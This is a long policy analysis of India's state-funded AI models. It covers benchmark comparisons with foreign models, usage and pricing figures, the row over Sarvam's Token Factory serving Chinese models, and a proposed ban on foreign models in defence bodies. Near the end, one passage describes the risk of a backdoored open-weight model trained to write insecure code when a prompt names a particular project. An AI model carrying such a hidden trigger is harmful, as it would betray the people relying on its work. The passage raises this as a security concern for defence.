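Soket has not yet delivered its largest model. In March 2026, Upperwal said the company was building a 120-billion-parameter model for all 22 scheduled languages, according to Financial Express' *IT firms eye Soket’s artificial intelligence model* (2026). EKA-1 has less than a quarter as many parameters and serves as a test of the design and data before the more expensive training run.

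BharatGen and Sarvam both plan to build models with a trillion parameters. BharatGen's would be almost 60 times the size of Param2, and Sarvam's would be about ten times the size of its largest model so far. Sarvam says its training methods are ready for much larger models, including specialised ones for coding and for conversations that mix speech, images and text.

A mixture-of-experts design would reduce the computation a trillion-parameter model needs, but not the memory. At two bytes per parameter, the weights alone would fill 25 H100s, compared with three for Sarvam-105B. The Mission has enough idle chips to run many copies, but each copy would need its chips side by side for as long as the service ran, and the short leases on the Mission's portal do not offer that.

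## Test results: how the Indian models compare with the leading foreign ones

On 9 November 2026 a government official told Business Standard that some of the Mission's models had reached up to 80 per cent of the capacity of the leading frontier models. The official did not name the models or cite a test.

### Eighty per cent of what?

Developers compare models with benchmarks, fixed sets of questions or tasks that are usually scored as a percentage. One model's score given as a percentage of another's is easy to misread. If the best foreign model scores 95 per cent and an Indian model scores 76, the Indian model has 80 per cent of the foreign score but makes nearly five times as many errors (24 in every 100 questions, against 5). The difference in errors matters more to anyone who has to check the model's work.

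The percentage also depends on the test. Agarwal and Jain (2026) collected published scores in August 2026 for *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models*. They work at the Unique Identification Authority of India, the government body that issues the national identity number. The last two columns below are derived from their figures.

| Test | Sarvam-105B | Best leading foreign model | Sarvam's share of that score | Sarvam's errors |
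|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge) | 81.7 | 91.6 (Claude Opus 5) | 89% | 2.2 times as many |
| LiveCodeBench (short programs) | 71.7 | 82.6 (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 87% | 1.6 times |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 78.7 | 94.1 (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 84% | 3.6 times |
| BrowseComp (long web searches) | 49.5 | 91.2 (Kimi K3) | 54% | 5.7 times |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions) | 11.2 | 64.7 (Claude Opus 5) | 17% | 2.5 times |

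The official's figure is fair for the first three tests but far too high for the other two. Even for GPQA it is somewhat high, because guessing among the four possible answers to each question earns 25 per cent. If only the marks above 25 count, Sarvam's share falls from 84 to 78 per cent.

The last row may be unfair to Sarvam. Agarwal and Jain list both scores as "with tools", meaning the model could search the web or run code. In its own results, Sarvam marks tool use on a mathematics test but not on this one, so its model may have worked without tools.

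Since August, OpenAI has released GPT-6 models, and Sarvam has updated its 105B model twice, in October and November.

### The developers' own scores

When Sarvam AI released the weights of its two models in early March 2026, it compared the larger one, Sarvam-105B, with three open-weight models of similar size, GPT-OSS-120B from OpenAI and GLM-4.5-Air and Qwen3-Next-80B from China. The four were almost level on academic knowledge, with MMLU-Pro scores between 80.8 and 82.7. Sarvam-105B did best on Tau2, a test of long customer-service conversations that require tool use, with 68.3 against 65.8 for GPT-OSS-120B. It did worse on SWE-bench Verified, which involves fixing real software bugs, with 45.0 against 57.6 for GLM-4.5-Air.

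Sarvam also compared the model with DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o4-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, which are all larger. All four dated from the first half of 2025, and Sarvam acknowledged that they were previous-generation models. It argued that developers should compare models trained with similar resources. That is a reasonable way to judge Sarvam's engineers, but a ministry choosing a model in 2026 can consider any model on sale.

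How well Sarvam-105B compares depends heavily on the rival chosen. Qwen3.5-397B, a newer Chinese open-weight model, leads it by 6 points on MMLU-Pro (87.8 to 81.7), which tests textbook knowledge, and by 31 points on SWE-bench Verified (76.4 to 45.0), which tests long practical work. These scores come from LLM Stats, a site that compiles published results.

Sarvam's account contains at least one slip. Its text gives the 30B model's score on AIME 2025, a school mathematics competition, as 88.3, but its table gives 80.0. The 105B model scored 88.3.

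The other teams have published much less. BharatGen has reported results for Param2 on six tests, including Hindi versions of two well-known English tests and a test of Indian culture called SANSKRITI. Sarvam has not reported results on any of the six, so we cannot tell which developer's model is better from their own figures.

Chariot announced in October 2026 that, in the ten most spoken Indian languages, its live speech transcription model was more accurate than every rival it had tested, according to Odisha Diary. The rivals included systems from Google and the voice company ElevenLabs, some of which had the whole recording before they began transcribing. Chariot also reports a gain for its language model, but this measures the effect of one technique and gives little indication of how the model ranks.

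Gnani claims that its 30-billion-parameter language model, gnani-evon-v3.3, beat Sarvam-30B in all 11 languages of the MILU test and the original Sarvam-105B in 10 of them. The model card, carried by the hosting company FriendliAI, also shows a near tie with GPT-5.4 nano, one of OpenAI's smallest models, at 79.46 to 79.69. Gnani had released this model by October, but in November officials still listed the company among those working towards a release, possibly of a different model.

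### Independent tests of general ability

Artificial Analysis ran both Sarvam models itself in April 2026. Its Intelligence Index combined about ten tests into one score.

| Model | Index score, April 2026 |
|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 33 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash (about 30B) | 30 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 27 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 23 |
| Sarvam-105B | 18 |
| Sarvam-30B | 12 |
| Sarvam-M (2025) | 8 |

GPT-5.2 had led the index in January with 51, so Sarvam-105B's score was about 35 per cent of the leader's. Sarvam-105B also scored far below GPT-OSS-120B, although the two had been close in Sarvam's own tests. The index includes harder and less familiar tests than the ones Sarvam chose.

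Much of the low score comes from two tests. On TerminalBench Hard, where a model has to complete programming jobs by typing commands into a computer, Sarvam-105B succeeded 1.5 per cent of the time and GLM-4.5-Air 20.5 per cent. AA-Omniscience tests factual knowledge, rewarding right answers, penalising wrong ones and letting a model decline to answer. Sarvam-105B scored minus 60 and Sarvam-30B minus 72, because they gave wrong answers when they could have declined. This is a serious fault in a model meant to answer citizens' questions about benefits or medicine.

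On Artificial Analysis's index of agentic tasks, in which a model works through several steps with tools, Sarvam-105B scored 25 and GLM-4.5-Air scored 21. This fits with Sarvam's good result on customer-service conversations.

Artificial Analysis has since replaced most of the tests with harder ones. Its *Sarvam* page lists nine tests, including office work, business software and scientific work at the command line, but shows no score for Sarvam-105B. *105B (high)*, a page on the model-data site LLMBase, gives the model an "intelligence" score of 6.2 without naming the index. If that score comes from a newer version of the index, the drop from 18 reflects harder tests, since the page still covers the March release of the model.

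### Tests in Indian languages

Sarvam's strongest claim, based on its own test, IndiVibe, is that its models beat much larger ones in Indian languages. Sarvam began with 110 prompts in English, 50 of them general chat and 20 each on science, mathematics and coding. It translated each into the 22 scheduled languages, in both the native script and the Roman letters many Indians use for messaging, to produce 4,840 prompts. Google's Gemini 3 compared pairs of answers for usefulness, fluency, correct language and length, judging usefulness against reference answers in English from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Sarvam-105B won 90 per cent of these comparisons on average and Sarvam-30B won 89 per cent.

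IndiVibe measures the quality of a model's conversation in Indian languages, including the informal Roman spelling that many tests leave out. But because the prompts were originally in English, it is a poor test of a model's knowledge of India.

The best comparison is in NVIDIA and AI4Bharat's *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026). In October they ran ten open-weight models through the same Indian-language tests. The table shows the results for six of those tests, and higher scores are better.

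| Test | Sarvam-105B (October version) | Sarvam-30B | Gnani 30B | Google Gemma 4 31B | Google Gemma 4 26B | Nvidia Nemotron 3.5 Super | Alibaba Qwen3 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MILU 1.5 (Indian exam questions) | 84.4 | 74.7 | 80.0 | 87.6 | 85.6 | 90.1 | 78.7 |
| IndicQuest (facts about India) | 51.2 | 36.6 | 45.0 | 61.8 | 57.6 | 66.4 | 34.2 |
| GPQA Diamond, translated | 72.5 | 59.7 | 64.4 | 84.4 | 79.8 | 88.2 | 58.5 |
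| IndicIFEval (following instructions) | 82.9 | 45.5 | 50.3 | 85.0 | 83.3 | 61.1 | 66.7 |
| WMT24++ (translation) | 48.0 | 16.4 | 43.9 | 50.8 | 49.2 | 45.1 | 40.1 |
| IndiVibe (usefulness) | 83.0 | 63.1 | 22.9 | 77.6 | 72.1 | 52.2 | 31.4 |

Sarvam-105B finished among the three strongest models overall, with Gemma 4 31B and Nemotron 3.5 Super. But it came first on only four of the 33 scores that Nvidia and AI4Bharat report for each model, and three of those four were from IndiVibe. On IndiVibe's measure of fluency, Gemma 4 31B scored slightly higher, at 80.3 to Sarvam-105B's 80.1. Sarvam-105B's advantage in conversation is therefore much smaller than Sarvam's own results suggested.

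Sarvam's results are worse on knowledge of India. Both Gemma models and Nemotron beat Sarvam-105B on MILU, whose questions come from Indian examinations. Gemma 4 26B, which anyone can download, scored higher than Sarvam-105B on five of the six tests in the table. It has a quarter as many parameters and uses about 4 billion of them per token, compared with Sarvam-105B's 10.3 billion.

Gnani's claim to beat Sarvam-30B on MILU held up, but Sarvam's updated 105B model scored four points higher than Gnani's. American models led the study even though it included no closed frontier models. The only Chinese model it tested was old and small.

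Nvidia makes Nemotron and so had an interest in the results, but it reported that Nemotron did badly in open-ended chat. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash graded the chat answers, which may have helped Gemma, another Google model. Some of Sarvam-30B's translation scores are so low that a formatting problem in its answers seems more likely than an inability to translate.

Translating an English test can also introduce errors. Nvidia and AI4Bharat found that a translator might drop the word "except", which reverses the right answer. In a genetics question, the choices R, r, RR and Rr can become identical in scripts without capital letters. After an AI model had checked the translations, native speakers reviewed a fifth of the questions it had passed and judged only 73 per cent valid overall and 47 per cent valid in Tamil. The team corrected the errors the reviewers found, but many probably remain in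 the questions that weren't reviewed. These errors affect every model's score, so small gaps between models mean little.

*IndicDBBench* (2026) measures how well models turn a question into a working database query. Sarvam-105B succeeded 20 per cent of the time in English and 13 per cent on average in Hindi, Bengali, Marathi, Tamil and Telugu, a drop of 7 points. GPT-5.6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, dropped 6.5 points, and Google's Gemma 3 27B, a general model, dropped 18.6. Training aimed at Indian languages may therefore have helped Sarvam-105B, but it did not remove the gap between English and those languages, and the model's English score was so low that it had few points to lose.

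*Inspect India Evals* (2026) ranks the older Sarvam-M first among five models, with an average of 74.4 per cent against 72.1 for Google's Gemma 2. On Indian culture, Sarvam-M scored 60 per cent and Gemma 2 scored 20. But nearly all the scores outside the general-knowledge test are multiples of 10 or 20, which suggests that each task had only five or ten questions. The other four models are also old. The ranking is therefore too weak to support any claim about Indian models in late 2026.

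### Speech, translation and documents

Speech is one of the Mission's more promising areas, because many Indians would rather talk to a service than type. Researchers score transcription by word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words per 100 words spoken. *SraVaani 1.0* (2026), a paper introducing an Indian speech model of that name, includes these results for three rivals.

| Language | Google Gemini 3 Flash | Sarvam Saaras v3 | IndicConformer | SraVaani 1.0 |
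|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 14.5 | 14.5 | 13.8 | 14.0 |
| Bengali | 24.7 | 25.0 | 22.7 | 19.8 |
| Gujarati | 19.1 | 19.5 | 19.0 | 19.0 |
| Kannada | 32.9 | 31.2 | 28.4 | 27.4 |
| Assamese | 23.2 | 19.1 | 18.5 | 19.4 |
| Konkani | 80.9 | 57.3 | 53.5 | 54.7 |

Sarvam's system is level with Google's in Hindi and clearly better in Assamese. It also makes far fewer errors in Konkani, but that test used only 11 minutes of audio, and Sarvam's system still got more than half the words wrong, which makes its transcript useless. IndicConformer, an open model from AI4Bharat, beat both systems in all six languages. Indian developers are competitive on these tests, though the strongest results in the table do not come from the Mission's 12 teams.

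Small Indian models built for translation also beat much larger general models. To choose a system for translating their training data, Nvidia and AI4Bharat tested candidates on sentences from English into 19 Indian languages and scored each translation by its overlap with a human one. AI4Bharat's IndicTrans2, with 1 billion parameters, averaged 46.2, and Sarvam's 4-billion-parameter translation model averaged 45.7. Gemma 4 31B averaged 42.1 at best, and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B averaged 34.2. In six less widely used languages, including Assamese and Santali, the two Indian systems led Gemma by more than 8 points.

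ICAI's *India's Sarvam AI Surges Ahead of Global AI Leaders* repeats a claim that Sarvam Vision, which turns scanned pages into text, beat Gemini and ChatGPT on tests relevant to Indian languages. Agarwal and Jain found no scores for Indian models on the standard tests of understanding images, such as interpreting a chart. A model can be good at copying text from a page but unable to interpret a chart.

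### Price and speed

Sarvam is openly competing on price with its latest model, Sarvam-105B-1711, released on 22 November 2026. It described the model as belonging to the "Flash-Lite" class, after Google's range of light, cheap models. In *India’s Sarvam AI Launches Upgraded 105B Model*, Kanchwala reports average scores on eight tests of conversational agents. Sarvam's model scored 73.9, almost the same as Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (74.0) and well above OpenAI's small GPT-6 Luna (66.3). The averages come from a post on X, and the model card describes the results as internal testing.

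Matching Flash-Lite is a respectable result, but it does not put Sarvam near the frontier. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* page presents the model as suited to large volumes of quick tasks and shows it working with a stronger Google model directing it.

The price gap is smaller than the reports suggest. Sarvam charges Rs 25 per million output tokens. The post on X converted this to about $0.15, less than a fifth of Flash-Lite's $0.85, but that would require an exchange rate of Rs 167 to the dollar. At the mid-2026 rate of roughly Rs 97, Sarvam's price is about $0.26, and Flash-Lite costs 3.3 times as much. *Sarvam Unveils Upgraded 105B AI Model* (Faisal, 2026) reports Sarvam's own claim of less than a fifth of the price, which could still hold if it includes input tokens. Sarvam charges Rs 10 per million input tokens, or Rs 0.25 when the model has recently processed the same text.

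These introductory prices last until the end of 2026, according to Sarvam AI's documentation. In April the company was offering both models free. Customers will not know the long-term cost until Sarvam sets a lasting price.

A lower price per token also doesn't guarantee a lower price per task, because a reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers and the customer pays for them. If Sarvam's model needed more than 3.3 times as many output tokens as Flash-Lite, it would lose its price advantage on output. However, its efficient tokeniser reduces the number of tokens it needs for Indian text. Artificial Analysis measures the cost and time per task for many models but lists neither for Sarvam-105B, so it is unclear which effect is larger.

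Sarvam reports that its 30B model produces three to six times as much text per H100 as a comparable Qwen3 model while replying to each user just as quickly. On a MacBook, it reports a gain of 20 to 40 per cent. Part of the advantage comes from software that Sarvam rewrote to run its model on each type of chip, and the same work on Qwen3 would narrow the gap.

The hardware needs are easier to verify. A compressed version of the November model takes up 65 gigabytes and runs on a single Nvidia workstation card with 96 gigabytes of memory. A state department could therefore run it in its own office, which it cannot do with Flash-Lite.

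### What the published scores leave out

Agarwal and Jain found that only one of the Mission's 12 teams, Sarvam, had published results across several kinds of task by August. They found no Indian scores in cybersecurity, image understanding, video understanding or scientific research. They argue that a missing score does not prove that a model lacks the ability, since the team may not have run the test or may have kept the result private. American developers also publish selectively. Anthropic, for example, had not published scores on three of the coding tests in Agarwal and Jain's review.

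This warning is fair for teams that had not released a model, but less persuasive for Sarvam. Agarwal and Jain say that there are no published Indian results for agentic coding, but Sarvam had reported 45.0 on SWE-bench Verified, and Artificial Analysis had measured its score on TerminalBench Hard at 1.5 per cent. Sarvam's weakness in agentic coding is a matter of ability rather than disclosure. Agarwal and Jain's proposal is still a good one. The government should make teams with large public grants report results on a fixed set of tests, and have outsiders repeat some of them.

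A model can also score well by repeating answers it memorised in training, even if it cannot solve similar problems. HumanEval and MBPP, two popular programming tests, have been public since 2021, and old examination papers of the kind MILU uses circulate online with their answers. In its account of its training, Sarvam describes filters for quality and difficulty but none for overlap with tests. Its foreign rivals' scores may be inflated in the same way, so the absolute scores are more doubtful than the rankings.

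The largest gap in testing is agent work in Indian languages. Nvidia and AI4Bharat acknowledge that translation cannot produce good tests of tasks that depend on tools or local settings. Existing tests can show whether a model answers a physics question in Odia, but not whether it can take a pensioner's complaint in Odia, find the right form on a government website, fill it in and notice that a document is missing. Indian companies are selling agents for this kind of work, and buyers have little evidence of how well they perform beyond the companies' own demonstrations.

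### Should India judge its models on narrower tasks?

Most requests to an AI system are simple. A bank that wants to answer callers in Marathi doesn't need a model that can solve research-level physics problems, and it pays for every token. Chaitra Vedullapalli, an AI specialist whom Singh interviewed, said that Indian demand was strongest for Indian-language models, office assistants and tools for fields such as health and farming. The electronics minister's target of a top-five place for each model in its sector follows the same reasoning, which the translation results also support.

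Narrow tests can make a model look better than it is, however, because its developer can keep narrowing the task until the model scores highest. Sarvam's best results came on the test it wrote. An Indian focus has not guaranteed a lead even on Indian subjects. Google built its Gemma models for worldwide use, yet they score higher than Sarvam-105B on MILU and IndicQuest, which test knowledge of India. Better general training seems to have mattered more than specialisation.

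The choice of model should depend on the job. Narrow tests are suitable for judging transcription, translation and customer calls, and the Indian models are good enough to compete in these areas. But the official who gave the 80 per cent figure was talking about replacing frontier models in defence and aerospace. Those departments need help with software, security and engineering, where the Indian scores are either poor or missing. Before banning foreign models, a department could test an Indian model and a foreign one on a few hundred of its own past tasks that contain no secret material, and count the mistakes each makes.

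## Usage evidence: which models Indians and their government use

Indians' use of foreign AI models grew between December 2025 and May 2026. The number using ChatGPT each month rose by about 33 million, and the number using Anthropic's Claude grew more than fivefold. In February 2026, PIB wrote that Sarvam "is reducing reliance on foreign AI systems". Sarvam may have won some work that would otherwise have gone abroad, but not enough to stop the overall use of foreign models from growing.

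### ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude

*Sarvam has India's AI edge, but can it survive Big Tech's shadow?* (Dhruvaraj, 2026) reported estimates of app use in India from Sensor Tower, a market-research firm. Sensor Tower bases its estimates on samples of phones and on app-store data.

| Service | Monthly users, December 2025 | Monthly users, May 2026 | Spending on the app, April to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
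| ChatGPT | 297 million | 330 million | Rs 112.8 crore |
| Google Gemini | – | 229 million | – |
| Claude | 13.3 million | 72.3 million | Rs 62.2 crore |
| Grok | – | – | Rs 20.4 crore |
| Perplexity | – | – | Rs 5.8 crore |

ChatGPT's 330 million users equal almost a quarter of India's population. Indians spent about Rs 201 crore in three months on the four apps in the last column, while the IndiaAI Mission spent Rs 276 crore in its first 22 months. Claude has far fewer users than ChatGPT, but its app took in more per monthly user over the quarter, about Rs 8.60 compared with Rs 3.40 for ChatGPT.

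OpenAI publishes weekly user figures from its own records. On 18 February 2026 it said that India had more than 100 million weekly ChatGPT users. In early November its managing director for India, Prabhjeet Singh, told the Economic Times that India had become ChatGPT's largest market by weekly users and that the number had doubled since January. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Executive Says India Is ChatGPT’s Largest Market by Weekly Users* (2026) notes that Singh gave no January figure, so the exact total can't be calculated. If January's number was close to February's, India had about 200 million weekly users in early November.

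The two sets of figures are hard to reconcile. If both are right, only about a third of the people who opened ChatGPT in a given month last winter used it in a typical week. Sensor Tower's monthly count also grew by 11 per cent between December and May, much more slowly than a doubling by November would suggest. Occasional users may have become regular ones, or most of the growth may have come after May. Sensor Tower may also have overestimated the number of occasional users. OpenAI's figure is the safer measure of regular use, while Sensor Tower's is more useful for comparing apps.

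Neither measure covers all usage. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) describes consumer data from individual plans only (Free, Go, Plus and Pro). Those data exclude accounts that employers and universities provide, and software that sends requests to OpenAI's models.

### Sarvam and the other domestic developers

Sarvam mostly reports how much work its systems do, not how many people use them. At its developer conference in July 2026, it reported more than 2 million conversations and 10 million API calls (requests from other programs) a day. Sarvam also said that its speech models transcribed more than 500,000 hours of audio a month and that its document systems had digitised more than 35 million pages.

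These units differ too much to add together or to rank against ChatGPT's users.

| Figure | Who counted | What one unit means |
|---|---|---|
| 330 million monthly ChatGPT users | Sensor Tower (estimate) | someone who used it at least once in the month |
| 100 million weekly ChatGPT users | OpenAI | someone who used it at least once in the week |
| 8.5 million Claude downloads, April to June | Sensor Tower (estimate) | one installation, even if nobody opens the app again |
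| 2 million Sarvam conversations a day | Sarvam | one exchange, often a phone call with several turns |
| 10 million Sarvam API calls a day | Sarvam | one request from a program |

Adding the user figures would not give the number of Indians who use AI, because one person may use ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude in the same month and be counted three times. Sarvam's two totals probably overlap as well, because an automated phone agent can make three API calls for each turn to transcribe what the caller says, compose a reply and turn it into speech.

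Revenue is a rougher but fairer basis for comparison. Sarvam's revenue grew thirtyfold in the year to March 2026, from Rs 1.5 crore to Rs 45.1 crore. In the following three months, Claude's app took in more from Indian consumers than Sarvam had earned in that whole year. The comparison favours Sarvam, because its figure covers the whole company, while Claude's excludes Anthropic's API sales to Indian businesses.

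Sarvam's co-founder Pratyush Kumar has said that India consumes a few trillion tokens a day and imports most of them. He did not explain his estimate, and he has a commercial interest in it because Sarvam sells tokens. If the total is 3 trillion and each of Sarvam's 10 million calls used 1,000 tokens, Sarvam would supply 10 billion, or about 0.3 per cent. At 10,000 tokens a call, its share would be 3 per cent. Its share would still be small if the true total were half as large.

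Sarvam also answers some requests with models of foreign origin. It built Sarvam-Translate on Google's open-weight Gemma 3, and the hosted version has answered more than 100,000 requests, according to Google DeepMind's *Sarvam AI built a translation model with Gemma 3*.

There are no comparable usage totals for BharatGen, Soket, ZenteiQ or Chariot. The last three released their Mission models only in November 2026, so they probably do not have many users yet. Use of open-weight models is also hard to count. If a bank runs EKA-1 on its own servers, or an officer runs Dhir offline on a phone, the developer may never know. Official figures will therefore tend to understate the use of domestic models, though the undercount is probably small compared with ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users.

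### How free plans affect the choice

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Go in India in August 2025 for less than $5 a month. It then made the plan free for a year for Indians who signed up from 4 November 2025, as 杨 reported in *OpenAI：印度反超美国，成 ChatGPT 最大消费者市场* (2026) on the Chinese technology site DoNews. An Indian company cannot undercut a free plan, so it has to persuade people that its assistant is better or reach people whom ChatGPT serves badly.

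Most Indian users have little reason to pay. ChatGPT's app revenue of Rs 112.8 crore a quarter is equivalent to about 780,000 subscriptions at $5 a month, or one for about every 400 monthly users. The number of subscribers could be higher, because Go costs a little less than $5 and some people may pay through OpenAI's website, but they are still likely to be a very small share of users. Prabhjeet Singh described turning users into subscribers as a challenge.

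The user counts therefore show what Indians choose when the price is close to zero, and are weaker evidence of what they would choose at full cost. The first free Go subscriptions ran out in November 2026, so figures for the coming months should show how many people stay and pay. Advertising is another way for OpenAI to cover its costs. *ChatGPT to run ads in India for users of Free, Go tiers* (Gupta, 2026) reports that the company announced advertisements for Indian users of those two plans in August 2026. If advertising pays for free access, the low price could continue after the promotions end.

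Sarvam hopes that language will matter more than price. Its other co-founder, Vivek Raghavan, said in November that about 57 per cent of people prefer to use AI in their own language, and that AI for India must put voice first. Prabhjeet Singh of OpenAI said that his company's real focus was Hindi and regional languages, and pointed to voice features and products designed for cheap Android phones. Sarvam may have an advantage here today, but OpenAI, the largest foreign supplier, intends to compete for the same users.

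Free consumer plans matter less to Sarvam's main business. A bank automating its phone line pays per token or per minute of speech whichever supplier it chooses, so it can compare prices and accuracy directly. Sarvam has a better chance with such customers than with people choosing a free chatbot.

### The dispute over Sarvam's Token Factory

On 17 November 2026, Raghavan told the Bengaluru Tech Summit that India risked becoming a "digital colony" if it kept renting foreign AI. "We are exporting data and importing intelligence," he said, comparing this to colonial India's export of cotton and import of cloth. Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026) also reported that Sarvam had just opened Token Factory, a service that sells access to Sarvam's models and foreign ones.

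Token Factory is an inference service that Sarvam runs on GPUs in India. A developer chooses a model, sends requests through one API and pays for the tokens the model processes. Business Standard described three parts: an engine that runs the model, a cache that stores sections of earlier prompts so the engine need not process them again, and a control plane that sends each request to a suitable machine. The API follows OpenAI's format, so a company that already uses OpenAI's models in its software can switch to Token Factory, or back, with few changes.

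Six of the eight models Sarvam offered at launch were Chinese and one was its own (Bordoloi, *Sarvam AI Offers Chinese Models*, 2026). The Chinese models came from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and Alibaba, and the eighth model was Google's Gemma 4 31B. By 19 November the choice of models had caused an online backlash (Bloomberg, *Sarvam Sells Access To Chinese AI Models*, in Deccan Chronicle, 2026). Critics objected that a company the government had subsidised to build Indian models was making money from Chinese ones. Some also worried about the security of data sent to Chinese models.

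Kumar replied on X that Sarvam had used the Mission's subsidised GPUs to train its 105B model from scratch, and served the other models on GPUs it had "privately procured, without any government support". Rediff reported his defence on 23 November in *Sarvam AI Co-Founder Counters Social Media Scrutiny On Token Factory* (2026).

Two days later S. Krishnan, MeitY's secretary, said "we do not see any misuse" of the Mission's support, according to Webindia123's *Sarvam did not misuse IndiaAI Mission support over Chinese model row* (2026). He said the support had been for building models, and Sarvam's commercial service was separate. Sarvam had delivered its 105-billion-parameter model and was working on one with a trillion parameters. He added that AI companies needed revenue and that several other startups had approached the ministry with similar services.

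Krishnan said he based his view on what Sarvam had told the ministry and on users' experience, which is much weaker evidence than an audit. Sarvam's account is still believable. The company had access to about 2,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips by August, and it had raised about $309 million in its latest funding round. That included $75 million from Nvidia and, according to CNA's *Indian AI model developer Sarvam raises US$234 million* (2026), $150 million from HCLTech. At Rs 97 to the dollar, the round comes to about Rs 3,000 crore, 12 times Sarvam's entire bill for subsidised training, so the company could afford its own GPUs.

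The critics' argument still had some merit. Government help with training costs left Sarvam more private money for other things, and the 105B model helped make the company worth investing in. Public support therefore contributed indirectly to the business that now sells Chinese models. But every subsidy to a private company works this way, and preventing it would require barring recipients from running any other business.

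Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan suggest a better standard, that a company receiving public support must remain accountable for the capabilities it was supposed to develop. Sarvam has done well by that standard so far. It came closer than any other Mission team to its planned model size, and it released a new version of its 105B model in the week of the dispute. The trillion-parameter model will be a harder test. If Sarvam delays it while Token Factory grows, the complaint that inference has distracted the company will be stronger.

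The practice was also not new. Dhruvaraj had reported in August that the inference platform Sarvam launched in July served open-weight models from Indian infrastructure. The row began only when the company listed mostly Chinese models alongside its own.

### What the episode shows about demand

Sarvam, which knows its customers well, decided that its own models were not enough to attract them. This suggests weak demand for those models, at least for general work such as programming, where the 105B model scored poorly in independent tests. Bordoloi defends selling other companies' models through Token Factory as a way for Sarvam to survive until it can build better ones, and compares it to American services such as Together AI and OpenRouter, which do the same.

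However, the list does not show how much customers use each model, and Sarvam 105B may still account for most of the usage. The useful figure would be its share of Token Factory's paid tokens, which Sarvam must have, since it bills by the token. If MeitY asked for that figure each quarter as a condition of further support, the government would have its first direct measure of whether Indian developers choose an Indian model when better-known ones are available through the same API.

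### Does hosting foreign weights in India reduce reliance?

Using DeepSeek's model on Sarvam's servers reduces some kinds of foreign reliance. DeepSeek cannot withdraw the copy of the weights that Sarvam already has or see customers' requests. For a business that mainly fears losing access overnight, moving from an American service to Sarvam's servers is an improvement.

It does much less for India's ability to build such models. Kumar himself warned Indians in June not to confuse access with ownership, in an interview with Business Today (*'Don't confuse access with ownership'*, 2026). By that standard, Token Factory mostly provides access. Sarvam can run today's Kimi indefinitely without being able to make the next one. If Moonshot AI stopped publishing its weights, Sarvam's customers would be left with a model that fell further behind each month, having replaced their dependence on American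 companies with a looser dependence on Chinese ones.

Keeping data in India is a weaker argument for Token Factory because OpenAI's models are also available through Amazon's Bedrock service, which reportedly processes requests within the country. Data on Indian servers may not be secure, either. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan cite a report from Dragos, an American cybersecurity firm, about inference providers that lost data or kept it despite customers choosing settings that should have prevented this. India has no mature security standard for such providers, so customers mostly have to trust Sarvam's word, as they would OpenAI's.

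Hosting helps Sarvam in the longer term by giving it practice in running large models cheaply for many customers, which it will need to do with its own trillion-parameter model. The income could also help pay for training. How much it helps depends on Token Factory's profits, which may be small because services selling the same open-weight models tend to compete mainly on price.

### What the government uses now

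While defending Sarvam, Krishnan said the government was using similar services internally, with open-weight models, because this ensures that "the data does not leak out of the country". He did not name the models. If any are Chinese or American, the government is using the kind of service that critics attacked Sarvam for selling.

Public institutions use American services openly. Dhruvaraj (2026) reported in *India is OpenAI’s biggest student market globally* that OpenAI is providing more than 100,000 ChatGPT Edu licences to Indian institutions. The recipients include the Indian Institutes of Management in Ahmedabad and Indore and the All India Institute of Medical Sciences in New Delhi, all public. Some future managers and doctors may therefore start work already used to ChatGPT.

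The clearest public use of Sarvam's technology is in Aadhaar, the national identity scheme, where it powers voice services in ten languages. It is unclear whether those services use a Mission-funded model, because voice services depend heavily on speech models, and Sarvam had several besides the two language models it trained with the Mission's GPUs.

SBI Life Insurance has a firmer link to the Mission. It is deploying Samvaad, which runs on Sarvam-30B, one of the two models that Sarvam AI trained on the Mission's computing. The insurer's main shareholder is the state-owned State Bank of India, so the deal is close to a public contract for a Mission-funded model. The deployment is meant to cover 80 million customers and 350,000 distributors, but far fewer people will have spoken to the system.

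The Mission's own 20 deployed solutions add little here, since the government has not said which models they use.

### The plan for defence and other critical bodies

On 9 November 2026, officials described to Business Standard a possible ban on foreign frontier models in critical departments. The possible ban was part of a wider push for state-owned sectors such as defence and aerospace to use more Indian models and agents.

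At that point it was only a plan. The officials described what the government was likely to do, but gave no date, list of departments or penalty for ignoring the request. The government had already asked defence bodies, which are developing their own language models for isolated networks, to review how they could use the Mission's models. Officials were also talking to the 12 teams about widening what their models can do, which suggests they know the current models do not yet cover what these departments need.

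Security is the main argument for the plan. An engineer who asks a foreign chatbot about a fault in a missile's guidance software reveals something about the missile to the supplier, whatever the supplier promises to do with the question. A foreign government could also order the supplier to stop serving India. The American limits of June 2026 made that danger much less hypothetical.

This argument is strong against online services but weaker against open-weight models. The most sensitive work is done on networks with no outside connection, which cannot use ChatGPT, so the choice there is between an Indian open-weight model and a foreign one such as Gemma or DeepSeek. On such a network, neither can send data abroad, and nobody outside can switch either off. The remaining danger is that a developer has trained the model to misbehave in certain circumstances, such as writing insecure code when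 a prompt mentions a particular project. Such a flaw is very hard to find by examining the weights. That is a good reason to keep foreign models out of weapons systems, but not out of every office in a critical department.

The second argument is that the government would be a valuable first customer. Sarvam's revenue is still small enough that even a modest defence contract would make a difference. Smaller teams such as Soket and ZenteiQ may need one even more. Departments would also supply difficult real tasks and error reports that developers could use to improve their models.

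However, the departments would get weaker tools for some of their most important work. Sarvam-105B is weak at programming, so a team defending military networks could have a far worse model than its attackers. If the official tool is bad enough, staff might also use ChatGPT on their own phones, which would leak more information than using a supervised foreign service.

A ban would also protect Indian suppliers from foreign competition. Sarvam would keep its defence customers even if a foreign model improved faster, so it would have less reason to catch up. Sarvam's position would be especially awkward if its debentures convert into shares, as officials expect, because the government would then subsidise the company, own part of it and be barred by its own rules from switching to a foreign model.

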